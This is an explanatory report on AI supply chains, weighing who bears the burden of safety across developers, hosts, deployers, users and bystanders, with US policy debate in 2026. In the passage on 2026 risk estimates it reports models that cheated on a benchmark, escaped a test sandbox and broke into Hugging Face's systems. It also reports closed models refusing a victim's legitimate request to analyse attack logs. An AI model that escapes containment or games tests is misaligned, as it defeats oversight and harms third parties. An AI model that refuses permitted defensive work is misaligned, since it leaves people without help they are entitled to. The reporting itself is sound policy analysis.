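# Neutral AI infrastructure and who carries the burden of safety

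## What neutral infrastructure means and who is in the chain

Many AI products contain parts that somebody else made. A company that sells an AI tool to hospitals or law firms rarely trains the model inside it, largely because of the cost. It adds its own software, data and interface to a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), training a model at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, costs an estimated $100 million or more. Health-care and legal organisations hold confidential data that general models lack, but most cannot afford their own model.

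The makers of these shared parts often describe them as neutral infrastructure. On this view, the makers supply a general capability, and whoever builds a product with it is responsible for making that product safe. Critics answer that this description shifts the work, the legal duty and the losses onto the people least able to bear them. In this dispute, an upstream developer is whoever makes the model, protocol or software library that others build on, and a deployer is whoever builds it into a product or service and puts it to use.

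### From the model's developer to the patient

Suppose a four-person firm sells doctors' practices a tool that reads a doctor's notes of a visit and writes a short summary into the patient's record. The firm downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run, and did no training of its own. It wrote the tool with a framework, a reusable software library for building AI applications or agents (programs that use a model to take actions in pursuit of a goal). The tool connects to the practice's record system through an agent protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, data and other agents.

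Such a firm is not unusual. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, cites a report that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and that 79 percent of developers build with them. The report is by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where Krikorian is chief technology officer.

Suppose the tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and a second doctor, who reads only the summary, prescribes penicillin. Several parties had some chance to prevent this.

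The model's developer chose the training data, ran the tests, wrote the documentation and decided to publish. Developers know their models' limitations and known ways of failing, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out, but they do not know how others will use them. With open weights the developer's control also drops sharply on the day of release. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing system Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, monitor use or make sure that its safeguards stay in place. (A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter, a permission limit, an approval step or a log.)

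The firm got the weights from a host, such as Hugging Face. A host decides what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on the files and who gets access. It can normally see the download but not what happens in the doctor's practice. Some hosts also run models for their customers. According to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, these hosts may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can.

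The maintainers of the framework and the protocol see their own code and the faults that people report to them. They can change the default settings, the documentation and the code. Buytaert's account of Drupal roughly shows the limits of their control. The Drupal project has no say over a fraudulent website that somebody builds with its software, but it does decide how to handle a privately reported security hole. Its team keeps the report private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

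The next party in the chain is the deployer, the four-person firm. It chooses which records the tool can reach, whether a doctor must approve a summary before the tool files it, and what the tool logs. Reed and colleagues write that many deployers have fewer people and less technical skill than the model's developer, even though deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. The user, here the doctor, knows best how the summary will be used but may not know about a weakness the developer found a year earlier. The doctor can check the summary against the notes, but may stop doing so when busy.

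Last is the bystander, a person whom a system can harm without that person having chosen, bought or used it. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for someone who "experiences the AI's action without having had any part in producing it". In the example this is the patient, who may not know that the tool exists. (The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" in senses of its own, which matter once legal duties come into the discussion.)

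Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each actor in the chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. Open weights do not solve this, they argue, because the software around an open model can stay opaque. They give the example of an imagined workplace support chatbot. An employee types a remark about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a mental health crisis, an open-weight model writes a response to the crisis, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Testing each component separately might not reveal any problem.

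Chains like this also make it easy to shift blame. The deployer can blame a change in the model, and the model's developer can blame the way the deployer integrated it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which an injured person may go from one support desk to the next without finding anyone who can remedy the harm.

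### What people mean by "neutral"

"Neutral" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

A technology is value-neutral if no moral choices are built into it, so that only its uses are good or bad. Krikorian comes close to describing open models this way when he writes that two developers can take the same model and build a scam-call operation or a nurse-advice hotline, and that the model doesn't distinguish between the two uses. Philosophers have long disputed whether any technology is neutral in this sense.

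A technology's terms of supply can also leave it open to all lawful uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires in its *Open Source AI Definition* that people may use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". Criminal law still applies to users, but the supplier adds no prohibitions of its own. An early draft of the definition put ethical and responsible deployment outside its scope, as "a separate conversation", and left open who should hold that conversation and with whom.

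Customers sometimes demand this kind of openness from suppliers. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the department designated it a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. A supplier that tries to restrict how its products are used may therefore face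 serious consequences, at least when the customer is a government.

Vendor-neutral means that no single company controls the technology. The Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, announced a new vendor-neutral home for agent software. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent protocol for connecting models to tools and data, and the payments company Block donated goose, an agent framework. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven as it becomes critical infrastructure for AI". This benefits the four-person firm, since no rival can take the protocol away or change it to suit its own products. But neutrality only describes who governs the protocol, which may still have strict or lax default settings.

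AI infrastructure can be neutral in one sense but not in another. An open-weight model from one company can be open to every lawful use without being vendor-neutral, and a vendor-neutral protocol can include contestable choices about what an agent may do without asking. The word "infrastructure" also sounds more neutral than it is. In *Open Source and the Future of AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation describes MCP, goose and several other projects as the infrastructure under AI agents and, in the same passage, as "a control plane for enterprise AI". If the second description is right, the people who design these projects hold some of that control.

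### Duty, work and loss

"Burden" also has several meanings. It can mean the legal duty that a court or regulator can enforce. It can mean the practical work of preventing harm, such as testing, setting permissions and watching for failures. Or it can mean the loss when prevention fails, such as an injury, a bill or a ruined business. The same party does not always carry all three.

A software licence can shift some of the burden of safety from the developer to the user. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*, a common open-source licence, the recipient gets the work "AS IS", without warranties, and is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". If the firm's model comes on these terms, the firm has to check that the model is suitable. It also assumes the risks of use, so it will struggle to recover its losses from the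 developer. However, these terms don't apply where the law requires otherwise, and they are an agreement between licensor and licensee, to which the patient with the allergy never consented.

Losses can also move when nobody changes a contract. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case close to the example. A company supplies speech-to-text software that transcribes doctors' dictation into a shared record system. It releases an update that improves performance overall but makes the software slightly worse at transcribing certain medical terms spoken in certain accents. A second company's model reads those records to estimate which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its estimates go wrong in some hospitals. Doctors respond less to high-risk patients, several hospitals let their contracts lapse, and the sepsis company faces possible lawsuits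 and the loss of its regulatory clearance. The sepsis company may not even know that the speech-to-text company exists, and the speech-to-text company may never learn that its update caused the problem.

The case is invented, so it shows how such a shift could happen, not how often it does. It also illustrates the distinction Hopkins and colleagues draw between preventing, halting, correcting and compensating for a harm. The sepsis company can halt the harm by ignoring dictated notes, but it cannot correct the transcription software, and it would have to trace the fault before it could claim compensation.

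A court might find the four-person firm fully liable for the patient's injury, but a firm that small may have no insurance and little money in the bank. In that case, the patient bears most of the loss even though the duty rests with the firm.

### Who is able to bear a burden

Whether a party can bear a burden depends on what it knows, what it controls, how much money it has, and how many products its actions affect.

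Existing guidance already assigns tasks based on knowledge and control. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives a task to whoever has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively, or substantially more of it than others in the chain. The model's developer is therefore responsible for tests that need direct access to the training data. Those who build on the model are responsible for using the developer's information, asking for more and reporting serious faults back.

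Control is harder to infer from a job title. The firm can write a system message, a standing instruction that the model receives before each user's request, telling the model to refuse certain requests or never to omit an allergy. How well that works depends on how firmly the developer trained the model to rank such instructions above a user's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these two open-weight models generally did worse on tests of this ranking than o4-mini, a model OpenAI hosted itself. It warns that a developer using a system message may therefore be less able to stop a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a model's refusals, than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

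Preventing harm and compensating for it both take money. The largest laboratories upstream have that money, but other upstream developers may not. Krikorian also reports that open models, despite their heavy use, collect only about four percent of the revenue. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from the firm's tool.

Scale is how far one action reaches. A fix in the model can help every product whose maker adopts the new version, while a fix in the firm's tool helps the firm's customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable when done in the model than when every downstream developer builds its own overlapping safeguard.

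One party seldom has all of these capacities. The four-person firm knows its customers and controls its tool's permissions, but it has little money and a small reach. The model's developer may have money and reach, but it knows nothing about the doctor's practice and gave up much of its control when it published the weights. A weaker party is therefore not necessarily worse placed to act. A firm with little money can still be the only one able to add a step that asks the doctor for approval.

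### Claims that evidence can test

The charge that neutrality shifts the burden onto those least able to bear it contains three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

A developer that calls its model neutral may only be describing an arrangement that contracts, law and engineering had already settled. Showing that the declaration shifted the burden of safety requires a comparison with what the developer would otherwise have done, owed or paid. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research from other policy fields suggesting that software providers have, in some settings, pushed risk management onto end users, and that this can undermine safety when those responsible lack practical control. How far these findings apply to AI still has to be established.

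When the burden of safety shifts, it need not fall on the weaker party. The law commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the Pentagon's "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government, which is about as strong as a customer can be, though the commentary adds that the government's procurement workforce is shrinking.

Leaving the task with the firm is a mistake only if someone else could have done it better. If nobody upstream could have caught the missing allergy, the arrangement may be hard on the firm without being a mistake. Perhaps the model's developer could have tested for omissions in clinical text, and perhaps only the firm could have made the doctor confirm the allergy list before the tool saved a summary. If both are true, the sensible question is how to divide the work between them.

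There are three broad positions on who should be responsible for safety. Some think safety should be handled at the point of use, because whether an output does harm depends on context that the upstream developer cannot see. Others think neutrality burdens the weakest, because it lets those with the most knowledge and money leave the safety work to small deployers, while bystanders suffer the injuries. A third group, including Buytaert, thinks responsibility should follow control, so that each actor answers for the choices it was able to make.

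## The case for safety at the point of use

Most people who want safety handled at the point of use support firm law on medical devices, lending, fraud and weapons that applies whether or not somebody used AI. But they oppose law on the model itself, for four independent reasons. A model has no access to what people do with its output. The law has long left general-purpose tools alone. Rules on model makers favour companies with large legal departments. And open models stop power from concentrating in a few hands.

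### What a model cannot see

The best-known statement of the first reason is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files.

Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a short message telling an employee that a project deadline is today and that she must open a link. The message itself is harmless, and a real manager might send the same one. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the fraudster builds separately and never shows to the model. A developer that wanted to be sure its model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails at all. An email scanner is better placed to catch the fraud because it can check where the link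 leads.

Suppose a model gets 10,000 requests for an urgent work email with a link, and ten come from fraudsters whose requests look like all the others. The developer can only allow them all or refuse them all. Refusing blocks 9,990 honest requests to stop ten dishonest ones, and the fraudsters can still write the emails themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask concerns synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

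A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. Tests before release would have to cover every task, tool and setting an agent might meet, including tools not yet built. The commentary therefore argues for continuous evaluation in real use over a one-time certificate.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and the same goes for reproducing copyrighted text that the model has memorised. Intimate images of adults are a harder case, since the model has no way to check whether the person shown consented. Many developers make their models refuse all such requests anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade. A model's lack of context therefore doesn't rule out a safeguard inside the model, but it does make the safeguard crude, so its value depends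 on how much harm it stops and how much honest use it blocks.

The essay is also mainly about misuse. It says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. The four-person firm had such an accident when its tool left a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary. A developer could test how often its model drops allergies from clinical notes without knowing anything about the doctor's practice.

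Agents weaken the phishing example too. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole fraud in its context. A careful criminal can still split the job among several accounts or models, but then has to do more of the work.

Even for misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would place some responsibility earlier in the chain, by requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. The host of a closed model is often its developer. A host can review hundreds of queries from one account, and can learn far more from them than from a single request. They cite the least-cost-avoider principle, under which the law puts a duty on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

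They also concede that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society". They expect dozens of adaptations, such as everybody having to learn new ways to judge whether a picture is real now that any picture may be AI-generated. Morally, they write, developers should bear some of this burden because they profit from the beneficial uses, but the law has no tool to make them do so. The context argument is therefore good evidence about where a defence against misuse will work, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. For example, the recipient's employer can run an email scanner while the model's developer helps pay for it.

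### Motors, programming languages and hammers

Other advocates argue from how the law treats older technologies. In late 2023, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. A motor can drive a blender, a car or the machinery in a bioweapons lab. Regulators can define a safe blender or a safe car, but they can usefully require little of a motor that might end up in either.

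Ng used the comparison to criticize proposals to judge a model's risk by the amount of computation its developer used to build it. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power a dangerous medical device. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one.

In November 2023 Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI made a similar argument against the European Union's plan to regulate foundation models, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Mensch pointed out that people write malware in the programming language C, and that governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than by regulating C. He thought that language models did not behave in any way that justified treating them differently.

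The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology startups, took up the theme in January 2025. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer and has no special regime for making hammers. He adds that the United States put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and instead held people to account for what they did with them. (Engineers have a related idea, the end-to-end argument, about which functions belong at the edges of a network.)

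The analogies hold for deliberate misuse of a general capability. Ng is also right that size is a poor measure of danger, but this is an objection only to rules based on size. A rule could instead depend on what a particular model does in tests, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network.

The hammer analogy also understates manufacturers' legal responsibility. Someone injured when the head flies off in ordinary use may have a claim against the manufacturer. The analogy therefore applies to the fraudster who misuses a model, but it helps little with the missing allergy, where the question is whether the product was sound.

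A C compiler turns C code into a working application but doesn't supply the skill to write malware, whereas an AI model can supply some of that skill along with the tool. The model's developer also trains it to answer some requests and refuse others, which the makers of motors and hammers can't do with their products.

Ng's proposals reach further upstream than his analogy does. He wants stricter rules for applications with more users, because a chatbot that talks to 100 million people can do more harm than a research project with 100 testers. He also wants large platforms to be open to outside scrutiny. A model inside thousands of products also reaches many people, even if each product is small. Ng's principle therefore seems to justify asking more of the model's developer, although he applies it only to applications.

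### Low estimates of risk from 2023 and 2024

It was easier to treat a model like a programming language when models added little to what an attacker could already do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported an assessment of marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model compared with existing models and other technology. The marginal risk was low for open models that find software vulnerabilities automatically but substantial for intimate images made without consent.

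Ng argued in 2023 that if AI made vulnerabilities easier to find, defenders would gain the advantage because they could patch them quickly. He acknowledged that some attackers might have much better AI than their targets, such as a state attacking a regional bank. Most of the biologists he had spoken to seemed to think that biological weapons would stay hard to make even with AI.

The cybersecurity estimates are now out of date. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with "unprecedented cyber capabilities", in April 2026. Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI were among those who changed their tone. In July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped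 from the sandbox meant to contain them during testing and used a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model host.

No fraudster had given those models a harmless-looking request, no deployer had put them into a product, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. A rule that covered only uses would hardly have applied until after the break-in, whereas better containment during testing might have prevented it.

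The incident also bears on Ng's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within 100 years. He multiplied three guesses: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system goes rogue, less than 1 in 100 that other systems fail to stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone. The product is less than 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration and called some of its assumptions debatable. Multiplying the figures is sound only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If leading systems share the same flaws, one going rogue makes it more likely that the others fail to stop it, and 1 in 100 may be too low. Ng also supported his first figure by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law by default. The July break-in shows that such knowledge may not keep a model within the law, though it doesn't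 show that extinction is likely.

But the same incident supports the context argument. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, and the company turned to open models that it could run itself. The closed models treated a victim's request as too dangerous to answer, the kind of mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted.

Stronger models have made wrong guesses about context more harmful, whether they let a dangerous request through or block a legitimate one, and they haven't made context any easier to see. When a model could only write a persuasive email, letting every request through did limited damage. If a model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, it may be worth restricting access, even though this will shut out some honest researchers. The evidence from 2026 concerns cybersecurity and doesn't by itself overturn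 Ng's view of biological weapons, where the laboratory work is a separate obstacle.

Some supporters of regulating use have accounted for this. In the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, deVadoss proposed regulating AI according to use but adding a tier for dual-use hazards, capabilities that serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes. This amendment seems sensible, but it gives up part of the original position, because somebody has to test a model to decide whether it belongs in the tier, and the developer is usually the first who can.

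### Who can afford to comply

The third reason is competition. Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that the creator of a model can't guarantee it will be used harmlessly, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can. If the law makes creators of such tools liable anyway, Howard wrote, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" will be able to create them. He wanted the law to regulate high-risk uses in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

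Ng suspected that some large companies wanted this outcome. He told the Senate forum that companies reluctant to compete with open-source software had an interest in stoking fear, so that licensing and reporting rules would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Perault makes the same case for startups, which cannot put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance. His employer stands to gain if startups do well, but the cost he describes is real, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

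Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members released in June 2026, would put its main safety duties on frontier developers (those that build the most advanced models) with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The sponsors also wanted to override a California law on publishing summaries of training data. One complaint in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, is that the California law has no size threshold, so it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories.

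A revenue threshold answers most of Howard's objection, but it could miss a capable and widely used open model that earns its developer little.

Moving the rules to the point of use doesn't necessarily spare small companies either. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* surveyed state AI bills and found that about three-quarters of them target downstream uses. Rules on use may therefore create most of the legal work for a small firm that sells its tool in many states. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from a newsletter otherwise friendly to deregulation, warns that regulating by use often gives regulators a far broader scope, even though it sounds market-friendly. A great many businesses use AI, while only a handful develop frontier models. The competition argument is a good reason to scale duties to a company's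 size, but a much weaker reason to place them downstream.

### Spreading power through open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on July 24 by a large group of technology companies, makes the fourth argument. It holds that being closed doesn't make a model safe, because intruders can steal it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If most of the economy depends on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure, and a few companies control technology that everybody needs. With open weights, many researchers can look for faults and build safeguards, and defenders can study attacks with models as capable as the attackers' own. Customers can also keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier.

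Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, even though they offer mostly closed models. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Axios notes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model, while Anthropic earns its revenue by selling access to models that only it holds. These interests are a reason to look at the arguments more than the number of signatures, though they don't make either side wrong.

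The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to increasingly capable open models for the same reason.

After release, somebody downstream has to do most of the safety work, and to that extent the letter supports handling safety at the point of use. But the admission also makes the developer's work before release more important, because the developer can't patch or withdraw copies that others already have. Buytaert's view that responsibility follows control leads to a similar conclusion. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for a demonstrated harm may be reasonable for software that a company can patch or withdraw. With open weights, thousands of copies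 may already be in use by the time a harm is demonstrated.

The comparison with open-source software has a similar limit. Many people can find a fault in an open model, but finding it doesn't repair the copies others have already downloaded. Each deployer has to learn of the fault and install a better version. Open release also doesn't guarantee variety. If most small firms build on the same popular model, they share its weaknesses, even though each controls its own copy.

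The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for one of the letter's claims, that defenders need models they can run without asking permission. That need is a reason to allow open weights, but not to exempt their developers from testing, documentation or liability. The letter mostly argues against prohibition and premature restriction, and doesn't make a case for such an exemption.

### The White House framework

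In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to write much of this position into law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations with no legal force of its own, calls on Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Under these recommendations, states could not regulate AI development, unduly burden people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

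States could still enforce their general laws, including those on child protection, consumer protection and fraud, against AI developers as well as users. They would also keep their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

The phishing case fits the third-party clause well. A state could prosecute the fraudster but could not penalise the developer whose model wrote the email. In *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Jenner & Block compares the potential shield to the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers.

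Such a clause has a respectable rationale. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a state fraud law that makes developers jointly and severally liable for misuse, so that a victim could claim the full loss from the developer alone. The law appears to regulate conduct, but it forces developers to redesign their models. If fifty states passed different versions, developers would in effect face fifty sets of design rules.

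However, many harms come partly from what a user did and partly from how the developer designed the product. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, contrasts two kinds of state law. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. An operator without them has broken the law whatever its users do, so Tran expects such a rule to survive. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt safeguards as their behaviour changes is more open to challenge, because a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for its users' conduct. Tran expects states to respond by writing narrower laws, which might be better targeted or might just do less. The clause would also let Congress avoid deciding whether Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, covers AI output.

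The clause's effect on the patient with the allergy is unclear. If "unlawful conduct" means crimes, the clause wouldn't apply, because nobody committed one. If it includes carelessness by the four-person firm, the model's developer might try to use the clause as a defence. But product liability is general law, which states may keep enforcing under the framework.

None of the four arguments justifies the whole framework. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted hosts to monitor for misuse, and a broad reading of the clause could stop a state from requiring that. Under the framework, Congress should also rely on existing agencies, each in its own field, rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That fits Ng's distinction between motors and appliances, since a medical regulator can judge a medical tool. But a general model belongs to no single field, so checking it might not be any agency's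 job.

### What Congress has done since

*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) reported that House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once, while the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies. Republicans did not all agree on liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would have given both developers and deployers a duty of care, which is a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

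The Great American AI Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, adopted only part of the framework. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. But Trahan's office said the draft would preserve product liability claims and state laws on deployment and use, and in describing the draft it did not mention protecting developers from claims over third parties' conduct. The draft would also have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent checks twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

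The White House was still looking for a deal in June, when *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had offered to support federal online safety laws in return for blocking state AI laws. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which scales its requirements to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

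By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and a federal power to block unsafe releases, combined with an override of state AI laws. No text was public when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

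In early December the newsletter Transformer listed three major proposals on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where there is no criminal user to blame. The ban on penalising developers for other people's crimes remains a recommendation.

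## The case that neutrality burdens the weakest

Supporters of safety at the point of use take the model or framework as given and ask what people do with it. Their critics ask who decided what it would be like, and who has to cope with the results. No single author makes the critics' whole argument, but work in philosophy, sociology and law supports five premises:

1. Design choices and default settings decide who has to act later to keep people safe.
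2. Calling the product neutral hides the fact that somebody made those choices.
3. Whoever comes next in the chain inherits the safety work without the knowledge, control or money to do it.
4. When nobody does that work, the losses settle on small deployers, users and bystanders.
5. Duties ought to fall on those who are able to discharge them.

If all five claims are true, neutrality puts the burden of safety in the wrong place. Only the claim about duties is moral, so a person could accept the other four and still deny that anyone upstream did wrong.

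### Bridges, tomatoes and default settings

Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a technology's design can settle a question of power before anybody uses it. His best-known example is about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner held that Robert Moses, the official who had the bridges built, wanted to keep poor and black people, who mostly travelled by bus, away from a public beach. Other scholars have disputed that account of Moses's motives, as Heyndels (2023) notes in *Technology and Neutrality*.

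Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester shows that a technology can harm people without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two people who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner adds that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before money and habit fix the early decisions in place.

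Default settings in software can shift work in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 small firms each build a product with a framework that lets an agent write to customers' records. If the framework requires a person's approval for these writes by default, its maintainers build the approval step once. If they leave it out, each firm has to realise it needs one and build it. If one firm in ten doesn't, 100 products will lack an approval step.

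The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended the neutrality of artefacts against Winner. As Boaz Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could observe them there, and nobody can. A plan of one of Moses's bridges shows numbers for the height and the depth of the roadbed, but neither number looks like a value. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves them to act. He also asks whose values an artefact is supposed to contain. A university stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a football player.

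Miller replies that a value can affect people without anybody noticing it. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, whether or not passers-by see the purpose. In his view, an artefact embodies a value if its function carries that value and requires physical features that have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels finds Miller's criticism of Pitt unconvincing and offers his own. He argues that people make an artefact to do something, so it is more than an object with a height and a weight. Historians and sociologists have ordinary methods for finding out what it was made to do and what else it does. He includes harmful functions that nobody intended, such as those of a camera that caused controversy in 2009 because it tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

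Heyndels's argument is stronger, since historians do establish what people built things for. But he refutes only the thesis that no artefact could ever embody moral values, and a single counterexample is enough for that. Critics still have to show that each model, protocol or framework they criticize embodies such values. On Miller's test, a framework without an approval step might not embody disregard for safety, because making agents faster is another reasonable justification for omitting the step.

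The argument about burdens does not depend on which side is right. Pitt grants that engineers' decisions involve values, such as when they weigh cost against safety in building a ceiling, but he considers this trivial because all human decisions involve values. Such decisions still determine how much work other people will have, just as a bridge with nine feet of clearance stops a twelve-foot bus regardless of what Moses wanted.

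### How developers describe their own responsibility

Evidence that neutrality hides these choices comes mainly from interviews. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including engineers, research scientists and project managers. The participants worked on four continents, at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one identified as men. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals.

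Software engineers divide systems into modules so that each team can work on its own part without knowing the details of the others. Widder and Nafus found that their participants divided responsibility the same way. They acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that preventing it was somebody else's job. People far upstream were particularly likely to call their work neutral. One compared his work to making equipment for a pipe manufacturer whose pipe ends up as a gun barrel: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

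Further down the chain, an engineer built a machine translation demo from ready-made components. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and believed "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also said "the data input was taken from official available sources", as though nobody had chosen it. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. They thought this engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, not making excuses. If they are right, engineers may treat their work as neutral more from a habit of thought than as a tactic.

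The sample is small and not random. The interviews record what people said, not how much harm their products did, and they do not show that developers who thought differently would have done more to prevent it. Widder and Nafus also mention profit as a reason developers ignore harms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a November 2026 paper, still draws on their work for the point that people may ignore harms outside the component they control.

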